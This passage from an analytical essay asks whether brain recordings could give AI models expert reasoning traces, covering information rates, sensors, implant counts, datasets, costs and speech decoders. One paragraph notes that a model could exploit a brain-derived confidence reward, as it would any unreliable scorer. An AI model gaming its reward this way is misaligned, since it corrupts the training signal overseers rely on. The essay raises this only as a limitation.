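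Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the 10 bits measure how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes doesn't. Half an hour at this rate comes to 18 kilobits, about 1/26,000 the size of the EEG file.

Several researchers have questioned Zheng and Meister's figure or reported higher ones. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. But listeners can often guess the next word from the previous ones, and a predictable word carries less information. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to account for this and got 13 bits a second for English conversation, which is close to Zheng and Meister's figure.

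*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also discusses a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thinking but not for the unconscious control of movement, which involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Paradromics makes a similar point with an imaginary body that has 14 major groups of joints, each with only 10 possible positions. Describing one posture of even this crude body takes about 47 bits. These are good objections if the aim is to control a robot arm, but choosing a research project is deliberate thinking, so they don't raise the estimate for the malaria researcher.

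Jiang has a more relevant reservation, which is that the 10 bits come from measuring behaviour, and the brain might contain a faster stream of plans and meanings that never reaches the hands or mouth. Jiang calls how fast it is an empirical question, but doubts that it is faster by orders of magnitude. Brain rhythms have similar frequencies in mammals with very different brain sizes, which suggests that the brain's timing is tied to the body it controls. Conscious choices and inner speech also have to pass through attention and working memory, which handle very little at once. In a news article, Caltech, where Zheng and Meister did their work, goes further and suggests that people would communicate at 10 bits a second even through a direct neural interface.

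Today's devices can be much slower than that. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports about 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second when people pointed at targets with a non-invasive BCI, and about 5 to 6 with a mouse. These rates measure deliberate cursor control, and a recording may contain information that the user can't use to move the cursor.

| Source | Bits per second | Total in 30 minutes |
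|---|---|---|
| Raw EEG file | 262,144 | 472 megabits |
| EEG, if relevant activity has 1% of the power of the rest | at most 118 | 212 kilobits |
| English conversation, allowing for context | 13 | 24 kilobits |
| Behaviour in general | 10 | 18 kilobits |
| Typing 40 words a minute | 4 | 7 kilobits |
| Pointing with the Brainfingers BCI | 0.3–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 kilobits |

The answer to Hubinger's question could be anywhere from almost nothing to a couple of hundred kilobits, and the upper figure depends on a guess about signal strength. The raw figure of 472 megabits can't be used to estimate the answer.

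A low figure wouldn't rule out the proposal. The researcher took a week to lose enthusiasm for the drug target, and a record of why might need very few bits. Finding those bits is the hard part, especially since, as Paradromics points out, there is no single area of the "inner brain" to connect a device to.

### What might be in the recording but not on the page

The proposal depends on the part of the recording, B\*(t), that is missing from the researcher's actions, A(t). Donoso gives the example of a person choosing their next word. Activity in different brain regions might reveal how rewarding they expect the word to be, how confident they are in their line of argument, how much effort it is taking and how good the alternatives look. When the malaria researcher types "diagnostic", the recording might show that "field study" was a close rival, which the text does not show.

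That might be hard to interpret, though. Jiang agrees that a powerful BCI could pick up competition between possible actions, and words that a person is preparing to say. But a word can also be active because the person is reading it, is suppressing it, or has been reminded of it by accident. "Field study" might appear in the recording because she was seriously considering it, or because the folder was on her desk.

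To be worth recording, the information also has to be something a model can't work out from text. A model can learn about three-dimensional space from enough photographs, even though each one is flat. It may likewise learn a great deal about how researchers make decisions from millions of papers, peer reviews, emails and forum arguments. The malaria researcher's paper doesn't mention her doubts, but plenty of other people have written about theirs.

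A record of thought could still add something, because many ways of thinking lead to the same choice. Picking one project out of three conveys at most 1.6 bits of information. From her choice alone, a model might infer that she prefers cheap projects, that she dislikes fieldwork, or that she wants a project the rainy season can't ruin. All three explanations predict that she would choose the diagnostic test, but they differ on how she would respond to an offer of an expensive field study in a dry region. If the record shows her thinking about the rainy season, that is good reason to reject the other two. Drawing on earlier work by Vapnik and Vashist, Csaky argues more generally that extra signals during training can push a model towards the structure that explains the answers, so that it generalises better.

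This is probably the best argument for recording thought. It assumes that the thinking is worth learning from.

### Why a trace is not a verifier

The malaria researcher may reason carefully and still back the wrong project. A reasoning trace helps to check her answer only if right answers tend to come with different traces from wrong ones, even when the answers look equally good on paper:

P(right | answer, trace) ≠ P(right | answer)

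Confidence is the obvious thing to look for, and Donoso suggests using confidence signals to give more weight to more reliable ratings. As a made-up example, suppose researchers give 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and a decoder detects confidence in 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence signal | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| No confidence signal | 18 | 24 | 42 |

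Before anyone looks at the recording, an answer has a 60% chance of being right. That rises to about 72% (42 in 58) if the signal is present and falls to 43% if it is absent. The signal provides about 0.06 bits of information about whether an answer is right, while a perfect verifier would provide 0.97. If each answer took half an hour, the researchers would have to store 472 megabits for each one to get that 0.06 bits.

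Even so, a weak signal can be useful in training. If the model gets a reward of 1 whenever the signal fires, right answers average 0.7 and wrong ones 0.4. A verifier would give them 1 and 0, so the model would need more examples to learn from the signal, but it would still learn to favor right answers as long as the signal's mistakes were random.

They probably wouldn't be, because people feel confident about fluent and familiar arguments, and a model could exploit the signal as it would any unreliable scorer. Once its wrong answers set off the signal as often as its right ones, the signal can't help tell them apart, and the 72% falls back to 60%. Recording a brain instead of asking for a rating doesn't prevent this. Donoso argues that some of the brain's responses are automatic and so offer some objectivity. Automatic responses are harder to fake, but they can still be mistaken. *Brain-Computer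 Interfaces for AI* (2026), by the EEG manufacturer g.tec, promotes using brain responses to validate AI decisions. The same caution applies there, because the response shows how somebody reacted to a decision, not whether the decision was right.

Recording more people helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose five researchers judge the same answer, all five confidence signals fire, and each signal is right or wrong independently of the others. A signal is 1.75 times as likely to fire for a right answer as for a wrong one (0.7 ÷ 0.4), so five signals multiply the starting odds of 1.5 to 1 by 1.75⁵. That gives odds of about 25 to 1, or a 96% chance that the answer is right.

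Experts in the same field are not independent, however. They read the same papers and often learned from the same people. Suppose each expert's estimate of a project's value is off by b + eᵢ, where b is an error they all share and eᵢ is the expert's own. Averaging over n experts gives an error of

b + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

As n grows, the individual errors tend to cancel out, while b stays exactly as it was.

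For centuries, doctors blamed malaria on foul air from swamps, which is why its name comes from the Italian for "bad air". If somebody had recorded the brain of every doctor in Europe in 1850, the recordings would have contained careful reasoning, intelligent doubts about details and confidence in the bad-air theory. Averaging them would have removed each doctor's quirks but kept the theory. The correction came from evidence outside the doctors' thoughts, when Ronald Ross found malaria parasites in a mosquito in 1897. If everyone would believe a theory equally firmly whether or not it was true, recording more people doesn't change the odds that it is true.

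A trace can break a judgement that is hard to check into smaller claims, some of which other people can check. The recommendation "choose the diagnostic test" is hard to evaluate, but the trace behind it might include the claim that the last field study failed because of the rainy season, which a colleague can look up. If the study failed because the freezers broke, the colleague has a reason to reconsider the recommendation. People or machines still have to check the smaller claims, which brings the same difficulties as process supervision.

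Developers could also keep the recordings until a project's results are known, then look for patterns of thought that preceded success. Donoso notes that old recordings may become more valuable as neuroscientists learn to extract new signals from them. But this approach still uses the project's outcome as the check, and outcomes are hard to train on because they arrive late and depend partly on luck.

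### Imitating good thinkers

One reply is that a model may not need a check if it has someone good to copy. Pretraining already works without anyone grading the text, and apprentices learn by watching experts whose decisions they cannot judge. If the malaria researcher is good at choosing projects, a model that learned to think like her should choose well too. *WBE and DRL* describes the approach as a kind of imitation learning in which the model imitates brain activity.

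Somebody still has to pick the good thinkers. This is easier than checking every answer, because one judgement about a person can cover hundreds of hours of recordings. But in fields where results take years, even experienced people have short track records. Someone who does no better than a coin flip has a 38% chance of getting at least six out of ten decisions right, compared with 63% for someone who is right 60% of the time. Ten decisions are too few to tell the two apart, so developers would probably fall back on reputation, which depends on the opinions of other experts who may share the same errors.

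There is also very little data so far for a model to imitate. Csaky notes that few datasets record brain activity while people speak or act freely, and that recordings of people listening or watching films are much more common. A model trained on those recordings could learn how an expert follows a story, which is quite different from learning how she chooses a project.

The other drawback is that imitation does little to make a model better than the people it copies. Training treats any departure from the demonstration as a mistake, even if it is an improvement. A model that learned from many experts could still beat each of them to some extent, because it could combine their knowledge and avoid their individual slips. In the formula above, it would remove much of eᵢ but keep b.

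AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, got past this limit in 2016. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Donoso asks whether human reasoning is already close to the best possible trade-off or whether much more efficient ways of reasoning exist, and proposes brain-trained models as a starting point for finding out. They might well be a good one. But to prefer a new way of choosing malaria projects over the researcher's own, developers would need a way to tell that it was better, and they are recording her because they don't have one.

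This ceiling may not matter much for now. A model only as good as an experienced researcher at deciding when to persist would be a clear improvement on the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested.

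## Choosing what to record and with which sensor

A developer who has found a good thinker to copy still has to decide which part of that person's brain activity to record. No device captures the whole brain neuron by neuron, so the choice of sensor limits what the recording can contain. Inner speech, the words a person says silently to themselves, would be the easiest to learn from because it is already in language. Two weeks of the malaria researcher's inner speech would make a readable document but would probably leave out much of her reasoning.

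### Thinking without words

The brain areas that handle language lie mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (2011), Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher used fMRI to find these areas in each volunteer separately. The areas responded little or not at all when the same volunteers did tasks involving arithmetic, working memory, cognitive control and music. Finding the areas separately mattered because their exact position varies from person to person, and averaging many brains can make two neighbouring areas look like one.

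Difficult problems tend to engage the multiple-demand network, a set of areas in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. Activity there rises as many kinds of task get harder. Amalric and Dehaene (2016) scanned 15 professional mathematicians while they judged whether advanced mathematical statements were true, and found that the activity was largely outside the language areas.

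A scan can show that a brain area is active during a task, but not whether the person needs that area to do the task. People with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, often after a stroke, provide better evidence of what the brain can do without language. Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three people with severe aphasia who struggled with the grammar of simple sentences but could still solve problems with brackets, as well as subtraction and division problems, where the order of the numbers matters. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson collect evidence of this kind in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), and conclude that people can reason in many ways without language.

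This evidence has limits. Most of the tasks were short puzzles or sums, while the malaria researcher is weighing facts that she mostly learned by reading. The people with aphasia had also used language for decades before losing it, which may have shaped how they think. And people may talk to themselves while reasoning even when they don't need to. So the researcher's inner speech probably contains some of her reasoning, but not all of it.

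How much of a person's thought a recording of inner speech captures also depends on the person. In *The phenomena of inner experience* (2008), Heavey and Hurlburt gave 30 students a device that beeped at random moments and asked them what had been in their minds just before each beep. On average, inner speech was present in about a quarter of the samples, but individual students ranged from none to three-quarters. In about a fifth of the samples, students reported a definite thought without words or pictures. A perfect transcript of the average student's inner speech would therefore be blank most of the time, though inner speech may be more common during difficult work than in daily life.

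Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared people who reported very little inner speech with people who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but was no worse at switching between tasks, which psychologists had thought people did partly by talking to themselves. If developers chose experts whose inner speech was easy to record, they would be selecting for a style of thinking, and nothing suggests that people who think this way are better at judging malaria projects.

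The alternative is to record the areas that do the reasoning, but their activity is hard to translate into words. Researchers can train a speech decoder because they know which words a person heard or tried to say, and can match each one to the brain activity at that moment. To train a decoder that recognises "she is considering the field study", they would need many moments when they knew she was considering it. She could press a button or say so, but this would interrupt her, and she may not notice every option she considers. Activity in the multiple-demand network is also a poor guide to what she is thinking about, because it rises for a hard sum as well as for a hard decision, and so may mainly reflect mental effort.

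### What each sensor can pick up

The skull conducts electricity poorly. The currents that neurons produce spread out through fluid, bone and skin on their way to the scalp, so an EEG electrode picks up a mixture of signals from several centimetres of cortex. The magnetic fields that MEG measures pass through the same layers with little distortion, so MEG can locate the source of a signal in the cortex more accurately than EEG (Thölke, Abdelhedi and colleagues, 2026, *A Roadmap for MEG Foundation Models*). But these fields are extremely weak, so the usual equipment has to stand in a magnetically shielded room.

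fMRI locates activity much more precisely, but the changes in blood flow that it tracks lag several seconds behind the neurons. Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity*, compared eight sets of recordings of people looking at pictures. The brain's response was near its strongest about 0.2 seconds after a picture appeared in EEG and MEG, and 4.5 to 9.5 seconds after in fMRI. The longest delay came from an experiment that showed each picture for eight seconds.

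At the speed of ordinary speech, the malaria researcher could think "the pilot looks wrong, so the drug target is risky" in about four seconds. She would finish before the fMRI response to the first word reached its peak, and the responses to all ten words would overlap. This delay matters much less for gradual changes, such as her loss of enthusiasm for the drug target.

Near-infrared devices shine light through the scalp and measure how much the blood absorbs. They fit in a cap, but they have the same delay as fMRI, and the light reaches only the outer part of the cortex.

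Electrodes inside the skull avoid the blurring and the delay. Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, says in *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI* that an electrode has to be within about a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron to record it individually. Electrodes on the surface of the brain pick up the combined activity of many neurons, and neighbouring electrodes record similar signals, so each added electrode provides less new information. Angle's company is developing electrodes that penetrate the brain, which are still in an early trial.

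The table compares the options. The prices are rough estimates by Banville and colleagues from published equipment hire rates, and cover only EEG, MEG and fMRI. The electrode spacings come from *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* by Patrick-Krueger, Burkhart and Contreras-Vidal.

| Sensor | Spatial detail | Timing | Coverage | Cost per hour | Portable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
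| EEG | Several centimetres | Milliseconds | Most of the outer cortex | $263 | Yes |
| MEG | Roughly a centimetre | Milliseconds | Most of the cortex | $550 | No, needs a shielded room |
| fMRI (standard, 3 tesla) | 2 mm | One image every 1.5–2 seconds, with a delay of about 5 seconds | Whole brain | $935 | No |
| fMRI (high-field, 7 tesla) | 1.8 mm | One image every 1.6 seconds, with a similar delay | Whole brain | $1,093 | No |
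| Near-infrared | 2–3 cm | Several readings a second, with a similar delay | Outer cortex under the cap | Not surveyed | Yes |
| Cortical-surface electrodes (ECoG) | Typically 10 mm apart | Milliseconds | The area under the sheet | Requires surgery | Moves with the patient |
| Penetrating electrodes | 0.4 mm apart, single neurons | Under a millisecond | About 4 mm by 4 mm per array | Requires surgery | Moves with the patient |

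Mineault and colleagues note that even at fMRI's 2 mm resolution, each measurement averages over tens of thousands of neurons. A penetrating array can separate individual neurons but covers less than a ten-thousandth of the cortex's surface.

Angle defends this trade by comparing it to an opinion poll. To predict an election in Idaho, it is better to poll people in Idaho than the whole country. The comparison works for movement and speech because neuroscientists know which parts of the cortex control the hand and the tongue. But nobody knows which areas to record from when someone is choosing between three malaria projects, and the relevant activity is probably spread over several.

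The best sensor therefore depends on the use. Transcribing inner speech requires fine detail at the speed of words, which favours electrodes inside the skull. When a person is surprised by a bad step in a model's argument, the brain produces a response within about half a second that is large enough to measure on the scalp, so EEG is a sensible choice. If a model is going to learn to predict brain activity, wide coverage may matter more than speed, which favours fMRI. To follow the malaria researcher as she weighs and drops options, developers would want both the coverage of fMRI and the speed of an implant, but no current device offers both in people.

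### Who has an implant, and where

Very few people have an implant, and most of the electrodes are in the wrong place for recording reasoning. Patrick-Krueger and colleagues found that 21 research groups had given implants to 67 people in trials between 1998 and the end of 2023. Of these people, 38 had penetrating arrays made by Blackrock Neurotech, 15 had electrodes on the surface of the brain, 10 had electrodes inside a blood vessel, and 4 had an early design in which nerve fibres grow into a glass cone. All the participants whose condition the reviewers could identify had an injury, a degenerative disease or a stroke.

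By mid-2026 the number had roughly doubled, to about 150 people, according to an estimate by Mariska Vansteensel, a BCI researcher in Utrecht, quoted in the Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*. The total has probably risen a little since. Neuralink announced 21 recipients in January, and Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the company gave a figure of more than 30 in November, when American regulators let it begin a larger trial.

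Other counts differ mainly in whom they include. ISPR's *Why brain implants are more than a sci-fi fantasy* (2026) puts the number of recipients "only in the hundreds". BCI Intel, an unsigned online tracker, lists more than 100 people for Precision Neuroscience alone, but they had electrodes on their brains only during an operation. The next table leaves them out and uses the tracker's figures from early 2026, except for Neuralink, which has a newer count, and Paradromics, which had its first long-term implantation in June, according to the newsletter Cortex Signals.

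| Developer or trial | People | Where the electrodes are |
|---|---|---|
| Blackrock Neurotech | More than 40 | Mostly in the motor cortex |
| Neuralink | More than 30 | In the motor cortex |
| BrainGate2 | 14 | Mostly in the motor cortex |
| Synchron | 10 | In a large vein beside the motor cortex |
| ONWARD Medical | 7 | On the surface over the motor cortex |
| Paradromics | First long-term implant in June 2026 | In the part of the motor cortex that controls speech |

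The rows may overlap, since the BrainGate2 trial uses Blackrock's arrays. University trials and Chinese companies account for much of the rest of Vansteensel's estimate. One of those companies, Neuracle, has approval to sell its device for use outside trials.

From the start, surgeons have favoured the motor cortex for BCIs because it sends commands to the muscles. According to Scientific American, the first person to receive a long-term BCI, in June 2004, was a man paralysed by a stabbing, and the researchers hoped to read the movements he imagined. Contrary Research similarly describes Neuralink's first product as a device that decodes movement-related signals. Speech implants also read commands to muscles, those of the mouth and throat. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on medical BCIs, compares these devices to repairing a broken wire between intention and action, and says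 that the patient's private thoughts, in prefrontal and other areas, "remain untouched".

This is a serious drawback for training AI on reasoning, although the essay means it as reassurance. Donoso suggests that models plan poorly partly because they lack anything like the prefrontal cortex's control, and few of these electrodes are in the prefrontal cortex. An implant in the malaria researcher's motor cortex might reveal only that she was about to type "diagnostic", which the typed text would show a moment later.

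There are exceptions. A group at Caltech has placed arrays in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps to plan movements and overlaps with the multiple-demand network. Willett and colleagues (2023) put two of a patient's four speech arrays in part of Broca's area, a frontal region long associated with language. Those two arrays picked up almost no information about the words she was trying to say, and the useful signals came from the motor areas.

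Researchers could also record from people with severe epilepsy. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on or in these patients' brains for a week or two to find where the seizures start, and the electrodes often cover parts of the frontal lobe. Many patients take part in experiments during that time. But doctors choose where the electrodes go, and medication and seizures can affect the recordings. Researchers also can't pick patients for their expertise, so it might take a long time to find one who knows how to choose between malaria projects.

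### The recordings that already exist

*LibriBrain100*, from Oxford (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026), includes the largest collection of MEG recordings from a single person listening to speech. It contains 104 hours of recordings from 33 people. About 80 hours came from one volunteer, "subject zero", who listened to all the Sherlock Holmes books, along with podcasts and sentences designed to cover the sounds of English. Subject zero presumably reasoned under uncertainty about who the culprits were, but the labels mark only words, sounds and silences, and the questions after each chapter tested whether the listener had paid attention.

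Other collections have the same limitation.

| Collection | Device | Hours | People | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriBrain100 | MEG | 104 | 33 | Listening to stories and sentences |
| Eight datasets compared by Banville and colleagues | EEG, MEG, fMRI | 498 | 84 | Looking at pictures |
| Cam-CAN, as used in one speech-decoding project | MEG | About 160 | 641 | Mostly resting |
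| Training data for BrainOmni, a model of brain signals | EEG and MEG | 1,997 and 656 | Many | Various |
| Conduit | Several non-invasive sensors | About 10,000 | Thousands | Chatting with a language model |

The figures for Cam-CAN and BrainOmni come from Thölke and colleagues, and Conduit's comes from the company itself. Conduit's recordings are the closest in the table to recordings of reasoning, since people may well have to think when they chat freely. But the company doesn't set participants difficult problems or track how their decisions turn out.

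Scientists do record reasoning, but usually in very short pieces. In one task from the Human Connectome Project, about 1,100 young adults judged whether the shapes in one pair differed in the same way as the shapes in another. Each person spent about six minutes on the task in an fMRI scanner, for a total of more than 100 hours, which is as much as LibriBrain100 contains. But each judgement took a few seconds, had a right answer and required no expertise. No collection in the table contains an expert working through an open-ended problem. If a large public collection of such recordings existed, the proposal's supporters would have good reason to cite it.

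The figures also don't show whether a dataset recorded a few people for a long time or many people briefly. Banville and colleagues found that decoding improved steadily as they added data from the same person, but that adding more people helped little. For this reason, Mantegna and colleagues built their dataset around one person. They also recorded about 40 minutes from each of 32 other people, and found that a model already trained on a lot of data could partly make up for having so little from a new person. If Conduit's 10,000 hours came from 4,000 people, the average would be two and a half hours per person.

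A decoder works best with many hours of recordings from one person, but averaging out an expert's individual mistakes requires recording more experts. Starting from a general model and adapting it to each expert may ease this conflict, but so far the evidence for this comes from people listening to stories or looking at pictures.

### How fast recording is improving

Better equipment might solve some of these problems. In 2011, Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s, a trend people have compared to Moore's law for computer chips. Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* and Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) still give seven years. Mineault and colleagues report that Stevenson has since revised the figure to six. They used a language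 model to find papers published since 1990, and from these they estimated doubling times of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging.

Under these estimates, a tenfold increase in the number of neurons recorded would take about 17 years if the number doubles every 5.2 years, 23 years if it doubles every seven, and only about five years if it doubles every 1.6.

For recording human experts, the slower trend for electrodes is the relevant one, though it comes largely from animal experiments. The fastest trend is for imaging, which here means calcium imaging. In this method, neurons carry a fluorescent substance that brightens when they fire, and a microscope records their light through an opening in the skull. Researchers use it in mice, fish and other animals, so the trend doesn't help with recording people.

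Human implants have improved at a similar pace. The array the first long-term recipient got in 2004 had 96 electrodes, and the device Neuralink first implanted in January 2024 had 1,024. That is a doubling time of just under six years for a single device, although some patients have had several arrays. Mineault and colleagues expect recordings of 10,000 neurons to be common by 2035. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so a recording that size would cover fewer than one in a million of them.

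Exponential growth in recording may bring only modest benefits. If a model's performance improves by the same amount each time the data doubles, such growth produces only steady improvement. Banville and colleagues found this relationship between data and performance when decoding pictures from brain recordings. They saw no sign of a ceiling, but each further gain needed about twice as much recording as the one before.

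The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) uses a newer measure, which multiplies the number of neurons by how often the device measures them, up to 200 times a second. This makes fast electrodes and slower microscopes easier to compare. The report acknowledges that the measure leaves out how long the recording lasts. Duration may matter more than the number of neurons when recording an expert's reasoning.

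### Hard thinking takes longer than a session

Subject zero's sessions lasted about three hours, with short breaks, and were at least a day apart. Most of the picture-viewing sessions that Banville and colleagues used lasted one or two hours. Single sessions with animals tend to end after three or four hours, which is partly why Mineault and colleagues want better long-term implants.

The malaria researcher took two weeks to decide. If she was awake for 16 hours a day, that is 224 waking hours. Spending three hours in a scanner on each of ten working days would be exhausting, and it would record 30 of those hours, or 13%.

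Her decision had three turning points: she began to doubt the pilot result, remembered the rainy season, and settled on the diagnostic test. If each was equally likely to happen at any waking moment, independently of the others, there is a 35% chance that the scanner recorded at least one of them and about a 1 in 400 chance that it recorded all three. These estimates are somewhat low, because she would be more likely to have such thoughts while working on the problem. But people often change their minds in the shower or on the way home, and lying in a noisy scanner may discourage new ideas.

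A missed turning point can also make the rest of the record misleading. If the researcher remembers the rainy season on Tuesday evening, between recordings, the record will show her leaning towards the field study on Tuesday and away from it on Wednesday, but not why. A model trained on it might learn that experts drop good options for no reason.

Developers could instead shorten the problem, for example by giving an expert a folder of evidence about three projects and 90 minutes to choose one. This would capture a complete decision, and many experts could work on the same folder, making their recordings easier to compare. It would leave out whatever needs more time, such as waiting for new results, sleeping on a decision or growing tired of a favourite idea. Those may be what current AI agents most need to learn, since the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on their best ideas so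 early.

Another option is to have the expert wear a portable EEG cap while she works. This would cover more of her day, but EEG has the poorest spatial detail in the table, and walking, talking and chewing would constantly interfere with the signal. Implants could in principle record for years, but Patrick-Krueger and colleagues found that the signal from some penetrating arrays got worse within a year and was useless within three, while others lasted four years or more. Continuous recording also makes it harder to know what a given hour of data is about, because she spends much of the day thinking about things other than her expert work, such as lunch and email.

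### What 1,000 hours would cost

A developer who wants 1,000 hours of experts reasoning about 90-minute problems would need 667 sessions. Each session takes two hours, because someone has to fit the equipment and explain the task, so the total equipment time is 1,333 hours. The cost estimates use the hourly prices in the sensor table and assume that the experts earn $150 an hour.

| | EEG | fMRI (3 tesla) |
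|---|---|---|
| Equipment hire, 1,333 hours | $351,000 | $1,247,000 |
| Experts' pay, 1,333 hours | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $551,000 | $1,447,000 |
| Cost per recorded decision | $826 | $2,170 |

These totals exclude the cost of designing the problems, analysing the data and replacing bad recordings. Banville and colleagues also warn that prices vary widely between countries and institutions. Even so, a large AI company could easily afford either version, so cost is unlikely to prevent a first trial.

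The comparison changes if the developer buys the equipment. *Latent neural source recovery via transcoding of simultaneous EEG-fMRI* (2020) puts an EEG system at about $50,000 and an fMRI machine, including support costs, at well over $3 million. A developer who bought the EEG system and paid a technician $50 an hour would spend about $317,000 in total, with the experts' pay as the largest item. For $3 million, the developer could rent an fMRI machine for about 3,200 hours, so a project of this size should rent one rather than buy it.

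Brain recording looks like better value when the person being recorded is highly paid, because the equipment adds proportionally less to the cost of their time. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (2026) models the choice between buying brain data and buying ordinary human labels, using the ratio of their costs. In one simulated fMRI setting, collecting any brain data stopped being worthwhile once a brain sample cost 20 times as much as a label. If recording and ordinary labelling produce the same number of samples an hour, an fMRI sample from a labeller paid $15 an hour costs 63 times as much as a label. For an expert paid $150 an hour, the ratio is about 7 with fMRI and below 3 with EEG. The threshold of 20 depends on the simulation's assumptions about noise and on a simple linear task, so it can't show that recording experts would be worth the money. But the comparison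 suggests that developers should record people whose time is already expensive.

A more serious problem is that the budget buys few decisions. The 1,000 hours contain 667 short decisions, while Yin and colleagues used 5,000 requests to train a small model to chat. If the developer instead followed experts through two-week decisions and recorded 30 hours of each, the same budget would cover 33 decisions. If ten experts shared the short decisions, to give each decoder enough data from one person, each expert would have to come in about 67 times.

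## Turning brain activity into readable steps

After 667 sessions, the developer would have 1,000 hours of voltages or blood-flow images, but no readable text. A decoder has to turn these recordings into a reasoning trace such as "the pilot looks wrong, so the drug target is risky." Decoders now produce almost perfect text for a paralysed man who is trying to speak. They make more mistakes when people speak only in their heads, and when people think freely, the output is mostly gibberish.

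### From voltages to sentences

The paralysed man, whom scientists call T15, has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. As Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues explain in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), the system handles each sentence he tries to say in four steps:

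1. It cleans the signal. It measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second, keeps the frequencies at which the pulses of nearby neurons show up, and subtracts noise that the electrodes share.
2. It extracts features. For every 20 milliseconds, it counts how often the voltage at each electrode crosses a threshold, which shows roughly how often nearby neurons fired, and measures the signal's power. This gives 512 numbers.
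3. It maps the features to sounds. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates the probability of each of the 39 speech sounds of American English, and of silence.
4. It chooses a sentence. A language model searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit the sounds, and a larger language model re-scores the best candidates.

Training the third step is awkward because nobody knows exactly when T15 tried to make each sound. Each recording is labeled only with its sentence, so the training algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the ways the sentence's sounds could line up with the recording, and adjusts the network to raise that total.

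The fourth step combines two kinds of evidence. In simplified form, each candidate sentence gets a score:

score = log P(recording | sentence) + λ log P(sentence)

The first term measures how well the brain activity fits the sentence. The second uses the prior, which is the language model's estimate of how likely the sentence is without considering the recording. The weight λ sets how much the prior counts.

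Scientists usually report a decoder's word error rate, which is the number of words they would have to add, remove or replace to correct its output, divided by the number of words in the correct text. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes an earlier implant system that had a word error rate of 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. When T15 repeated sentences from a screen, his decoder had a word error rate of 0.8%.

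He also used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, including for his full-time job. He rated 53% of his 183,060 sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13% and marked 26% as mostly correct. These figures are lower partly because he often ran several sentences together, and one wrong word meant the whole entry could not be rated exactly right.

Attempted speech has three advantages for decoding that the malaria researcher's doubt about her pilot result lacks. T15 chooses each word and tries to move his mouth to say it, the electrodes sit where the commands for those movements arise, and the scientists can train the decoder on sentences they gave him.

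### Speech that people hear

Scientists who work without implants mostly study people listening to stories, because the scientists then know every word and when it began. Listening is further from free thought than T15's speech, since the words come from someone else, but it shows most clearly what a scanner can pick up.

In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) used fMRI to record three listeners for about 16 hours each. fMRI is too slow to separate individual words, so the team tested candidate text against the recordings. A language model generated possible continuations of a sentence, a second model predicted the brain activity each would cause in that listener, and the decoder kept the continuations whose predicted activity best matched the recording.

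The decoder's output often had the right gist in different words. When a listener heard a speaker say she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who hadn't started learning to drive. In a word-for-word comparison, more than 90% of the words were wrong, only slightly fewer than when the language model wrote without any brain data. The gist might be enough for a reasoning trace, but the decoder could get the topic right and the conclusion wrong, such as by producing "the drug target is safe" when the person thought "the drug target is risky".

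MEG is fast enough to follow single words. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli et al., 2025) tested a decoder on MEG and EEG data from 723 people. In the best result, the right word was among the decoder's top ten out of 250 candidates 37% of the time, compared with 4% by chance.

Part of that success probably came from the timing of the words rather than from brain activity. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) retrained the decoder on recordings of LibriBrain100's main volunteer listening to Sherlock Holmes. The decoder receives a whole sentence at once, as a set of three-second recordings that each begin at the start of a word. Because these recordings overlap, the decoder can infer how long each word lasted. That helps it guess the word, since a very short word is more likely to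 be "the" than "detective".

The decoder picked the right word out of fifty 22.3% of the time with real recordings, and 22.0% of the time with artificial signals that contained no brain activity but overlapped in the same way. When it had to handle each word separately, which removes the timing clue, its accuracy on real recordings was 9.5%, compared with 2% for guessing.

Jayalath and Parker Jones then tested a decoder that can't use this clue on 100 short sentences that a patient might need. They gave it a list of 92 words to choose from, the number of words in each sentence, and the time each word began. The decoder combined five separate recordings of every word.

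| What the decoder used | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model only | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings only | 74.3% |
| Brain recordings and language model | 36.6% |
| Recordings matched to the wrong words, and language model | 88.3% |
| Artificial noise and language model | 97.1% |

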